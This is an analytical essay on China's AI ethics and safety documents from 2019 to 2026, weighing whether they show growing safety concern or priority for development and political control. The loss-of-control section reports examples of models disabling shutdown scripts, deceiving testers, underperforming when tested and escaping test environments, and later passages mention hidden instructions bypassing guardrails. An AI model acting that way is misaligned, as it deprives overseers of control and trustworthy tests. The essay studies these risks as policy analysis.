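# How China's official AI ethics and safety documents present Chinese priorities

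## The documents, their authors and the ethics texts of 2019 to 2021

Since 2019, Chinese state bodies and institutions close to the state have published statements on how people should develop, use and govern artificial intelligence. The five core texts are three statements of ethical principles from 2019 and 2021, a diplomatic proposal from 2023, and a framework on AI risks that has come out in three yearly versions since 2024. In 2025 a group of Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It presents itself abroad as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the mostly governmental bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks.

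Observers disagree about what these documents show about China's priorities. Some see a real and growing concern about safety. Others see a government that puts economic development and political control first, or one that mainly wants influence over international rules. These readings can overlap, and how to interpret a text depends largely on who wrote it and what force it has.

Three public bodies recur in the table below. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) backs the ethics texts. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and AI. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC's guidance. "Non-binding guidance" means a text that recommends conduct but imposes no legal duty or penalty of its own.

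| Text or body | Date | Issuer | Tie to the state | Intended audience | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing AI Principles | May 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) | Research academy with backing from MOST and the city of Beijing | Researchers, developers and users, in China and abroad | Non-binding guidance |
| Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI | 17 June 2019 | National New Generation AI Governance Expert Committee | MOST's expert committee | All parties involved in AI development | Non-binding guidance |
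| Ethical Norms for New Generation AI | 25 September 2021 | The same expert committee | MOST's expert committee | People and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI | Non-binding guidance |
| Global AI Governance Initiative | October 2023 | Ministry of Foreign Affairs | Central government; Xi Jinping announced it | Other governments | Diplomatic proposal, non-binding |
| AI Safety Governance Framework | September 2024 (1.0), September 2025 (2.0), September 2026 (3.0) | TC260 | Standards committee under the CAC's guidance | AI developers, deployers, operators and users | Non-binding guidance |
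| CnAISDA | February 2025 | Eight research institutions and universities | Its leaders report government support; the exact tie is unclear | Foreign AI safety institutes and summits | None: an organisation, not a rule |

These documents are "official" only in a loose sense. *From What to How* (Morley, Floridi and colleagues, 2019) describes BAAI as a research academy backed by MOST and the Beijing municipal government. TechNode, a news site on Chinese technology, pointed out at the time that the State Council, the country's chief administrative authority, neither wrote nor endorsed the Beijing Principles, but thought MOST had very likely approved them. The expert committee is closer to government because a ministry created it, but its members were academics and company researchers.

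State media tend to blur these differences. Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, a report for the state broadcaster CGTN, called the expert committee "the AI branch of the Chinese government". China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) credited the third version of the Framework to the Chinese government as a whole, whereas the cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) names only the standards committee. However, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), TC260 drafted the text under the CAC's guidance, together with research institutes, companies and one of the CAC's own technical centres. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that the Framework is not compulsory law, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick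 when they supervise companies.

CnAISDA's official status is the least clear. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) found no clear sign that it was a government office, although some of its eight members are under ministries. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found its leaders' claim of government support credible but its exact relationship with the government unclear.

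### What *anquan* means

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全), which appears throughout these texts, means both "safety" and "security". Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全*, a Wuhan University paper on terminology, says that safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security concerns the harm that outside threats may do to the system. A self-driving car that misreads the road because its perception is poor has a safety problem, while one that an attacker breaks into remotely has a security problem. Britain signalled a change of mission when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, but a translator who uses *anquan* for both words cannot show that change. Zhao proposes that Chinese engineers adopt a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

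The Chinese word 安全 can mean safety or security, and two English versions of the Ethical Norms render it differently. Article 1 of the Chinese original, in the Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021), gives the Norms' aim as promoting 公平、公正、和谐、安全. The English version in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which has "fairness, justice, harmony, safety and security". *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has "fairness, justice, harmony, and security". Someone who reads only the CSET version could take the Norms for a text about guarding against threats and miss that the drafters may equally have had accidents in mind.

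The surrounding words sometimes determine whether *anquan* (安全) becomes "security" or "safety" in English. Article 20 forbids uses of AI that endanger 国家安全, 公共安全 and 生产安全. AGORA translates these as "national security, public safety and production safety", although the Chinese uses *anquan* in all three. The cover of Framework 3.0 also translates the word in two ways, as "Safety" in the title and as part of "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

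The word also has a political sense, which matters more for judging priorities than the engineering distinction does. Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of official terms, explains that the Party's concept of comprehensive national security covers politics, the economy and culture, and that its main goal is to protect Party rule. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found this sense in standards that the CAC released in March 2025 in the name of AI safety. They list 31 main risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, whose view China Media Project reports and disputes, argues that the term has also begun to cover international concerns, including existential risk. The word can carry both meanings, so a Chinese official who calls for AI *anquan* may mean reliable engineering, protection from hackers,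 political stability or human control over advanced systems, and often doesn't have to specify which.

### The Beijing AI Principles

Zeng Yi, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting of the Beijing AI Principles, and BAAI led their release. The fifteen principles are in three groups. The English text of the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* gives the date as 25 May 2019, while BAAI's *Beijing AI Principles* (2019), a reprint in a German data-protection journal, gives it as 28 May.

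Seven of them concern research and development:

- **Do Good** and **For Humanity** ask that AI benefit people and the environment, and that developers respect human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights.
- **Be Responsible** and **Control Risks** ask developers to think through the ethical, legal and social effects of their products, and to make systems more robust, reliable and controllable.
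- **Be Ethical** covers fairness, transparency, explainability and accountability.
- **Be Diverse and Inclusive** and **Open and Share** call for attention to people whom AI applications easily neglect, and for open platforms in place of data monopolies.

The three principles on use are Use Wisely and Properly, Informed Consent, and Education and Training. Informed Consent includes a way for users to revoke their data or leave a service when something unexpected happens.

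The five principles on governance are less familiar from Western lists. Optimizing Employment urges caution about applications that could have a huge impact on jobs. Harmony and Cooperation calls for governance across borders and disciplines to avoid a "malicious AI race". Under Adaptation and Moderation, rules should keep pace with the technology without hindering its proper use. Under Subdivision and Implementation, more specific guidelines should follow for particular fields. The last principle, Long-term Planning, calls for continued research into the dangers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence" might bring. AGI usually means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds them.

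That clause is short and commits nobody to more than research and "strategic designs", but it was notable for 2019. TechNode singled it out as a point on which the Beijing text had more substance than the principles adopted days earlier by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

The published list of endorsers includes Peking University, Tsinghua University, two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and an industry alliance. TechNode and *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), a survey of national approaches, also list Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent as endorsers. Endorsement required little of these companies. TechNode thought the drafters were sincere but found the text hard to take seriously given the country's surveillance programmes. In the same month, Alibaba brought its smart-city system to Shanghai, with 1,100 facial-recognition cameras.

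### The Governance Principles

MOST's expert committee published its own list on 17 June 2019, about three weeks after BAAI. New America's *Translation* (2019) names seven members. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University chaired the committee. Li Renhan came from Shanghai University, Huang Tiejun from Peking University, Gao Qiqi from the East China University of Political Science and Law, and Zeng Yi from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zhou Bowen worked for the online retailer JD.com, and Yin Qi for Megvii, which makes facial-recognition software. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor outside the committee, reportedly sent written recommendations, and the introduction to the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee's *新一代人工智能治理原则* (2019) mentions an online call for suggestions and several rounds of consultation.

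The same few people appear across the series. Zeng Yi had just led the drafting of the Beijing Principles, and BrainCog's *Advisory and Working Groups* lists his later posts on expert groups at UNESCO and the United Nations. Xue Lan later became a leading figure in CnAISDA, of which BAAI is a member. The range of issuers in the table therefore makes the authorship look more varied than it is, at least for the ethics texts and CnAISDA.

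The committee's eight principles are:

1. **Harmony and friendliness.** AI should serve the common well-being of humanity, conform to human values and promote harmony between humans and machines.
2. **Fairness and justice.** Developers should eliminate bias and discrimination in data, algorithms and products.
3. **Inclusivity and sharing.** AI should support green development, narrow regional disparities and help disadvantaged groups adapt.
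4. **Respect for privacy.** Individuals have a right to know and to choose, and should be able to revoke permission to use their data.
5. **Safety/security and controllability.** Systems should become more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable.
6. **Shared responsibility.** Developers, users and others should obey the law and accept accountability.
7. **Open collaboration.** Countries should work towards broadly accepted international rules, with full respect for each other's principles and practices.
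8. **Agile governance.** Authorities should promote innovation while they find and resolve risks, and research on more advanced AI should continue.

Much of this repeats the Beijing Principles, but the terms "AGI" and "superintelligence" are gone. The eighth principle instead calls for studying and anticipating the potential risks of "increasingly advanced AI", which keeps the substance. The clause on respect for each country's own practices is new, and it reads as if it came from a government that does not want others to judge its methods. The obligation to obey laws and standards is also more prominent than in the Beijing Principles.

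A year later Xue Lan judged the principles a partial success. In Yicai Global's *China's AI Principles Have Met With Initial Success, National Committee's Head Says*, he said that more AI companies had written internal policies based on them, but that firms needed to do more, especially on user privacy. Xue was assessing his own committee's work, and he did not say how many companies had written such policies.

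### The Ethical Norms

In September 2021 the committee developed its principles into the Ethical Norms, a 25-article document closer to a code of conduct. Article 3 contains six basic norms: improve human well-being, promote fairness and justice, protect privacy and security, ensure controllability and trustworthiness, strengthen accountability, and raise ethical literacy. Eighteen more specific requirements follow, grouped by four kinds of activity: management (planning, lawmaking, standards, resource allocation and supervision), research and development (scientific and technical work), supply (the production and sale of AI products and services), and use (their purchase, consumption and operation). Because management includes lawmaking and supervision, the Norms address officials as well as companies, which the 2019 principles did not do explicitly.

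The fourth basic norm, on controllability, is the most concrete part of the text. Humans must keep full power of decision, with the right to choose whether to accept an AI service, and to withdraw from an interaction with AI or suspend an AI system at any time. AI must always remain under human control. Small differences in translation matter here. CSET's version has a right to "terminate" systems, but the Chinese verb, 中止, is closer to "suspend". AGORA's version has "meaningful human control", a phrase familiar from Western debates on autonomous weapons, although the Chinese has no word for "meaningful". Article 16 adds that suppliers should tell users when a product contains AI and offer a simple way to turn the AI mode off.

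Under the heading of ethical literacy, the committee asks people to understand ethical issues objectively and neither underestimate nor exaggerate ethical risks. This instruction can restrain a company that dismisses harm, and can equally be used against a researcher whose warnings officials find inconvenient. The Norms contain no test for distinguishing exaggerated warnings from well-founded ones.

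The Norms also specify no means of enforcement and no punishments, as CSET's editors note. Many articles nonetheless use legal language such as "must not", "forbidden" and "strictly forbidden". The closing articles put the committee in charge of interpreting the Norms and guiding their implementation, and invite government departments, companies and universities to write more detailed rules. The Norms took effect on the day of publication, yet AGORA lists them as "proposed" rather than enacted, which shows how poorly such a text fits the usual legal categories. Three of the six basic norms later reappeared as criteria in the trial guideline on ethics review that ten government departments issued in April 2026, according to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026).

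### Shared and distinctive values

Western institutions were producing similar lists at the same time. Morley and colleagues cite a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found five themes, each in more than half of the documents: transparency, justice and fairness, the avoidance of harm, responsibility, and privacy. All five also appear in the Chinese texts. Morley and colleagues compared the Beijing Principles with lists from the EU, the OECD and AI4People, a European expert project, and found them remarkably similar. However, their table includes only the research and development principles and leaves out the governance principles, where the Beijing text differs most from the others. They called the consensus "fragile" because different lists use different terms and nobody can be sure that the meanings match.

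*Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* notes that the Chinese principles, like AI ethics guidelines elsewhere, were not legally enforceable.

The three Chinese texts all stand out for invoking the "community of common destiny" or "shared future" for humanity, a standing formula of Chinese diplomacy, and for appealing to harmony. Zeng Yi saw harmony as the difference from the West. He told CGTN in 2019 that many companies were developing "human-centric" AI, while China wanted to promote harmony between humans and ecology. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) traces the idea to a national textbook on engineering ethics in which "the group precedes the individual, and harmony precedes conflict". Zeng's own Harmonious AI Principles go well beyond any official text and include a proposal that AI should have privacy.

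The contrast with human-centred ethics had ended by 2021, when the first of the committee's basic norms included both "people-centred" (以人为本) and human-machine harmony. The same passage gives priority to the public interest, which supports the view in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of governance frameworks, that Chinese AI ethics places collective well-being above individual autonomy. But the same article of the norms also gives individuals the rights to refuse, leave and suspend an AI system.

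The most sustained comparison is Fung and Etienne's *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021), which sets the eight Governance Principles against the seven requirements of the European Commission's expert group on AI: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The two lists overlap a great deal, but Fung and Etienne argue that the same words can mean different things. In their account, the European list comes from the Enlightenment and sets limits to protect individuals from known harms, while the Chinese list comes from Confucian thought and points developers towards a collective good. Their example is fairness, where the European experts think of people who face discrimination over gender, ethnicity or disability, and the Chinese committee also writes of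 regional disparities, whole industries and data monopolies.

Parts of Fung and Etienne's argument have weak support in the texts. They contrast a European "must be fair" with a Chinese aim to eliminate prejudice "as much as possible". The committee's Chinese text and New America's translation both call for eliminating bias without that qualifier. The phrase may come from the English version they cite, on China Daily's website. Their other example of softer Chinese wording is accurate, since the committee asks only that systems "continuously improve" transparency. They also maintain that China does not approach AI governance by asking what AI might become, but this is hard to reconcile with the eighth principle's call for research on the risks of more advanced systems.

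Fung and Etienne claim that European privacy protects people from both companies and the state, while Chinese privacy guidelines target only companies and malicious actors and leave the state full access to personal data. But the fourth Governance Principle names no type of actor and opposes "any" theft, disclosure or other illegal collection of personal information. Article 7 of the Ethical Norms counts against the claim more directly. It requires those who manage AI, including officials, to respect privacy, freedom and dignity, and it prohibits the improper use of power against people's legal rights. Fung and Etienne could not have considered this article, because their references date from June 2021, three months before the Norms came out.

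A narrower version of their point still holds. The two texts rule out only "illegal" or "improper" data collection, so neither prevents the police or a ministry from collecting data when the law allows it. Neither gives citizens a procedure for challenging the state, but under the European guidelines people should be able to contest decisions made by AI systems and seek redress. The Chinese and European texts set out much the same respect for privacy on paper, but they differ in what a person can do when the state fails to respect it.

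## The reading that concern about safety is real and growing

The case that Chinese officials take AI safety more seriously each year rests mainly on the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has revised it twice since 2024, and comparing the versions shows which risks the drafters added or moved and what responses they recommend. Earlier ethics texts raised similar fears, in the 2019 clause on long-term planning and the 2021 right to suspend an AI system, but neither went into detail.

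### How the Framework works

All three versions follow the same method, which Xinhua sums up as risk classification, technical response and comprehensive governance. They sort risks into classes, match them with technical measures for developers, service providers and users, and add broader measures such as regulations, training and international cooperation.

The first version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024), ends with a table that pairs 26 risks with numbered measures. It pairs illegal or poisoned training data, for example, with five measures, which include protecting intellectual property, excluding sensitive data about weapons, and filtering out wrong or biased data.

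The 2024 version had two classes of risk, one for flaws in the technology and one for its applications. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European standards project in China, the second version added a class for wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and pressure on energy supplies. TC260 kept all three classes in version 3.0:

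- **Inherent risks** come from the models, algorithms, data and computing facilities themselves. They range from invented facts and bias to poisoned data and stolen model weights.
- **Application risks** arise when people use AI wrongly or maliciously, or when it fails in use. The list opens with AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. AI in robots and other machines comes next, and then AI-driven cyberattacks.
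- **Derivative risks** concern society as a whole. They include effects on social structure, the environment, culture and ethics, and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

In 2024 the list of application risks began with information content, including threats to "ideological security". Illegal output still comes up several times in version 3.0, but the list now starts with what AI systems do. The order of a list proves little about priorities, but the change fits the explanation the law scholar Wen Yuheng gave on state television. In the transcript on 华侨网, he says that models moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks at the end of 2025, so the drafters gave agents more attention in version 3.0.

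The practical guidelines changed too. Version 1.0 addressed developers, service providers, users in key sectors and general users separately, while the later versions follow the stages of an AI system's life, from development to everyday use. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) described version 2.0 as a move away from a static list of risks.

### Loss of control in the three versions

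Loss of control is the best test of this reading, but the Chinese term, 失控, has more than one meaning. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), a Tsinghua University publication, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes between a machine that stops working as its rules or users intend and people losing the ability to direct a machine. A delivery robot that veers into traffic is an example of the first, and an AI system that prevents its operators from switching it off is an example of the second. In debates about advanced AI, people usually mean only the second.

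Version 1.0 contains both meanings. The first appears among the "real-world risks", where TC260 lists systems in finance, energy or transport that go out of control through improper use or outside attack. The second is the last of the 26 risks, listed under ethics as "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". This entry describes a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware, seeks power and tries to seize control from humans.

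The only technical measure against this in the closing table is that AI systems in key sectors, such as government departments and critical infrastructure, should have efficient emergency controls. That would help a power company whose AI system fails, but it would do little about a model that copies itself from its developer's servers. Elsewhere, the guidelines say that users in key sectors should keep AI under human control and be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident.

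Version 2.0 of the Framework made preventing loss of control one of its governing principles. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, point to a new appendix on trustworthy AI that begins with loss of control. The appendix calls for a human control system at critical stages, so that people keep the final authority to decide. For extreme situations, it suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" to stop the AI system itself.

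In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 writes that AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress, as models learn to optimise and improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the technology's speed and direction will go beyond what people can foresee and control.

The 2026 text also reclassifies AI that acquires outside resources by itself. In 2024 this was a future ethical risk, but it is now listed among the inherent risks, as a fault that models may show while pursuing an ordinary task. The 2026 text adds that a model may get around security measures, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions.

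A box in the text gives examples from industry reports. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of an isolated test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. TC260 concludes that such behaviour calls into question whether people can control and interrupt AI systems, and whether safety tests give valid results. The box names no model or company, and the drafters cite no tests by Chinese regulators. But they treat the reports as evidence about present technology, a large change from the speculative list of 2024.

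The principles also changed. The 2024 version promised timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By version 3.0, the list included risks to human survival and development. Version 3.0 also calls for research into consensus rules for catastrophic AI risks, in a sentence that names innovation as the first priority. Its fifth principle describes agents that go out of control as a prominent risk, and calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control at all times.

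Agents get their own appendix, which fills nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese half of the document, but much of what TC260 says about them in the main text is ordinary computer security. The four kinds of agent risk concern identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, the tools that agents call, and their memory. Typical examples are stolen credentials, poisoned tools and leaked data. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, noticed the same emphasis in another Chinese report on agent security. Its newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* says that report dealt mainly with "near-term operational risks", although the report's limits on agents' autonomy suggested some concern about human control. The growth of the agent material is therefore weaker evidence for this reading than the passages on deception and shutdown.

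### Weapons, open-weight models and jobs

Sheehan and Singer see a "significant evolution" in the risks version 2.0 covers, and give three main examples. Their case is strongest on jobs. In 2024 the drafters wrote vaguely that AI was changing "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". A year later they predicted a significant fall in demand for traditional labour, and worried that people who rely on AI would lose the ability to study, research and create independently.

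The change on weapons is smaller than Sheehan and Singer suggest. Version 1.0 had already warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill that non-experts need to make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It had also told developers to keep sensitive data in these fields out of training, and the measure that Sheehan and Singer quote from version 2.0 is worded nearly the same way. Version 2.0 added an explanation of how the danger arises, saying that terrorists could get the relevant knowledge through systems that look up documents and use them to write an answer.

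Anyone can download and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. In 2024 TC260 warned that flaws in a foundation model could pass to products built on it, but it mentioned open-source release only as something to encourage. Sheehan and Singer call version 2.0 of TC260's framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. The new version warns that defects could spread as users adapt the models, and that open weights would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones.

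### Grading the risk of a system

Version 1.0 recommended that the authorities grade AI systems and register those above a certain level of computing and reasoning capacity. In version 2.0, TC260 introduced a scheme for grading risks by three factors: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Version 3.0 keeps the three factors and calls for measures that match the grade.

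Suppose a city buys an AI agent to dispatch ambulances. The agent would score high on the first factor if it planned and gave orders by itself, and lower if it only suggested a route to a human dispatcher. Its use would raise the grade in either case, because a mistake can be fatal. The third factor depends on whether the agent serves one district or a whole province. A health regulator might grade an agent that only advises dispatchers in one district as a moderate risk, and one that runs the service across a province as a major risk. For the province-wide agent, the regulator could ask for more testing, constant monitoring and a way for dispatchers to take over at once. Another regulator might reasonably grade both higher. Sheehan and Singer find the scheme "a bit bureaucratic" and still rather general. It is meant for regulators in each sector to adapt.

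This method is better suited to assessing the risks of finished products than the risk of loss of control. While the ambulance agent is in its developer's laboratory, it has no patients and hardly any users, so it could score low on two of the three factors however capable it is. But models in the cases that TC260 cites broke out of their isolation during testing. A regulator could correct for this by giving the intelligence factor much more weight, at least for the most capable models.

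### Who holds this reading, and how far

Few observers hold this reading without reservations. Sheehan and Singer see growing concern about open-weight models and loss of control, and an attempt to anticipate large-scale risks. But they also expect control over political content to remain the main reason for binding rules, and judge that in 2025 China gave more weight to development than to risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They conclude that the technical detail may be a sign of real substance behind safety language that had been mostly symbolic.

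A speaker in ChinaTalk's 2026 discussion *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that safety had risen "much higher on the agenda" in Beijing but that the government had not made up its mind. The speaker thought officials were responding mostly to advances in the technology, and partly to groups inside China that had raised the issues with the leadership. The Framework's history fits this account, since the passages on agents and on models that resist shutdown followed reports of such behaviour.

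In 2024, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* described version 1.0 of the Framework as "including frontier risks", meaning risks from the most advanced models. A speaker in *AI Policy in China*, a talk from the same year, said that the Framework covered these risks extensively, but that it remained to be seen how far the final standards would include them. On 10 September 2026, four days before TC260 released version 3.0, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and the biological risks of AI. The regulator's concern makes it less likely that the new passages reflect only the interests of a standards committee.

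Chinese experts are more positive. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an explanation of version 2.0, cited by Sheehan and Singer, that the treatment of extreme risks was one of the most important changes because it brought existential risks into policymaking. He also told China Daily that the Framework brought China closer to international norms, so he evidently saw a foreign audience for it. Wen Yuheng, in an interview that China Daily excerpted, called the inclusion of agents and robots a "structural shift" because what an agent does online can now affect the physical world. He denied that safety rules would stifle innovation. Both men were explaining a new official document in public, and neither criticized it much.

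Some people with influence over testing seem to share the concern. Zhou Bowen, who sat on the 2019 expert committee while at JD.com, now directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to *AI Safety in China #26*, he also chairs a group whose vice-chairs include people from state testing bodies and a research institute of the police ministry. At its first meeting, in March 2026, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance".

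### Whether a listed risk is a priority

A committee can easily add a risk to a list. Sheehan and Singer ask how the Party ranks the nearly thirty risks in version 2.0, which lists them without ranking them. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated research institute, published a ranking some months before version 3.0. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that CAICT judged risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because it would be very harmful but was unlikely in the near term. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries ranked higher, at medium priority, although they do less harm. CAICT also wanted long-term monitoring of loss of control, so it had not dismissed the risk. Its ranking shows that an official body can describe a risk as extremely severe and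 still give it lower priority than everyday problems.

Version 3.0 answers part of this objection. TC260 no longer treats dangerous autonomy as remote, which undermines CAICT's reason for the low ranking, and it singles out agents and catastrophic risks in the principles. But Version 3.0 only asks people to watch self-accelerating AI and to study rules for catastrophe, and it doesn't specify in either passage when a developer should stop training a model or delay its release.

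Some of the countermeasures are also thin. Version 2.0's only proposal for addressing the risks of open-weight models was to better assess how security flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer found "unsatisfying". In version 3.0, TC260 explains more precisely that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer cannot repair every copy afterwards. TC260 also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their rules. The interviewer who spoke to Wen said the new version also prohibits certain conduct in downloading and using open-source models. Such prohibitions may guide companies that want to comply, but a criminal who has already downloaded a model can ignore them.

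Restrictions on release would be stronger evidence of concern, but the record on them is mixed. Before version 3.0, Tech Policy Press' *Will China crack down on open weight models* inferred that officials saw no unacceptable risk in the open distribution of three leading Chinese models, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. In September 2026 Concordia AI reported that GLM-5.3 was coming out in stages, and in late October it concluded that new Chinese export controls on AI would not end open-weight releases.

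Testing is the other area where officials could turn concern into practice. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, told China Central Television that the Framework combines companies' own assessments with third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. In the same broadcast, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. His remark is good evidence that people inside the system take the problem seriously, and that in September 2026 they still lacked the tests the Framework relies on.

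## The reading that development and political control come first

Sceptics explain the missing tests by saying that officials put their effort into what matters most to them, which is economic growth and control over information. The claims about growth and control are separate, and the evidence for each is different. A government could pursue fast growth without censoring chatbots, or accept slower growth in order to censor them.

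### How the texts rank development and safety

In 2019 the expert committee opened its Governance Principles with the aim of promoting the "healthy development" (健康发展) of AI. In the Chinese text, it also called for better coordination between development and governance, and for AI that is safe, reliable and controllable. The word "healthy" allows for limits on development, but the committee did not say which aim should take priority if they conflict.

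TC260 was more explicit. In its opening principles, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" and in the next line says to "prioritize the innovative development of AI". It also makes preventing risks "the starting point and ultimate goal". Version 3.0 combines these ideas in one sentence, which calls promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The passages on loss of control have grown a great deal since 2024, but this ranking has stayed the same.

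Two aims cannot literally have equal weight if one of them comes first. The phrases are compatible only if innovation is the purpose of AI policy and safety is a condition that officials must meet while pursuing it. The first detailed principle in version 3.0 supports this interpretation. TC260 wants regulators to be tolerant of new technology and to use "sandboxes" (supervised trials that leave companies room to make and correct mistakes), but also to hold a safety "bottom line".

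But the principles do not specify where that line is. Suppose a developer has a model that would help hospitals but has resisted shutdown in tests. The "first priority" supports releasing it with safeguards, the "bottom line" supports waiting, and "equal weight" does not decide between them. The regulator would have to decide, probably by following whichever phrase senior officials were stressing at the time.

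Chinese institutions tend to deny that development and safety conflict. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) describes a "safety core" that must sit inside the "development flywheel" for the industry to grow sustainably. Yao's *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China* (2025) describes the objective as seizing the opportunities of rapid progress while guarding against the risks of unchecked development. CAICT's reason for safety is that industry needs it. That is a good argument for preventing fraud and data leaks, which drive customers away, but a weaker one for delaying a profitable model to guard against an unlikely catastrophe.

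TC260 also counts obstacles to China's development as safety risks. Since 2024 its list of inherent risks has included foreign export controls that cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. The danger here is to Chinese industry rather than from AI, which shows how easily *anquan* can cover economic aims.

Sheehan and Singer judge that development takes priority in practice as well as in rhetoric. They place the Framework alongside the AI+ Plan, through which the Party wants to use AI to upgrade the economy and ease problems such as deflation and an ageing population. They say officials hope technical standards and model tests will contain the risks without burdensome new regulations.

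The balance can shift, however. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), China put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. When DeepSeek-R1 brought Chinese models to the global frontier in early 2025, China's leaders became more confident. They promised to create and improve AI laws, but also encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster.

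A rule on AI companions that the CAC and four other agencies issued in April 2026 shows such trade-offs in detail. Industry's interests counted for a lot, but they did not always prevail. *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, by Concordia AI, compares the rule with its draft. The agencies narrowed the rule to services that offer continuous emotional interaction. They dropped a requirement for a person to take over the conversation in emergencies such as suicidal thoughts, and asked only for "necessary intervention measures" and contact with a guardian or emergency contact. They also changed a chapter's title from "service regulation" to "service promotion and regulation". But they strengthened the protection of children and banned virtual partners for minors.

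### Why content comes first in binding rules

Sheehan and Singer call control over politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far, with privacy, discrimination and effects on workers as secondary concerns. The choice of regulator helps explain this. The CAC, which China Media Project places directly under the Party's propaganda department, could extend its existing controls on information to chatbots. Content is also comparatively easy to check, because an inspector can ask a chatbot a question and read the answer, while methods for measuring whether a model might escape human control are still immature everywhere.

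The standards of March 2025 put "core socialist values" at the top of a list of 31 risks. Developers must filter training data and build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, which they update at least once a month. Before a company can legally launch a model in China, it must file the model with the CAC and meet the CAC's standards. A body that helped draft the March 2025 standards also helped write a set of sample questions. These treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research and public art as possible forms of extremism.

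Alex Colville, who wrote China Media Project's analysis, asked three Chinese models to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation programmes. The models from DeepSeek and Zhipu AI recommended none and described the government's efforts to preserve traditional culture. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones. One question to three models is a small test, but the answers are as expected given the sample questions. Colville concludes that "China's first priority is control for political ends".

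Colville acknowledges that some of the 31 risks match international standards. In the introduction to its translation of the final national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, CSET also highlights procedures to keep personal information and unlicensed copyrighted material out of training data. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter requirements, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

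TC260's Framework treats illegal information partly as a technical fault. Version 3.0 warns that attackers may use hidden instructions to get a model past its guardrails, and that false or biased training data may disturb its "value alignment" (价值观对齐) and lead it to produce illegal information. Safety researchers usually use "alignment" to mean making a model pursue the goals people intend. TC260 also uses the word for keeping the model within Chinese law, so a company can describe censorship and protection against dangerous misuse as the same kind of work.

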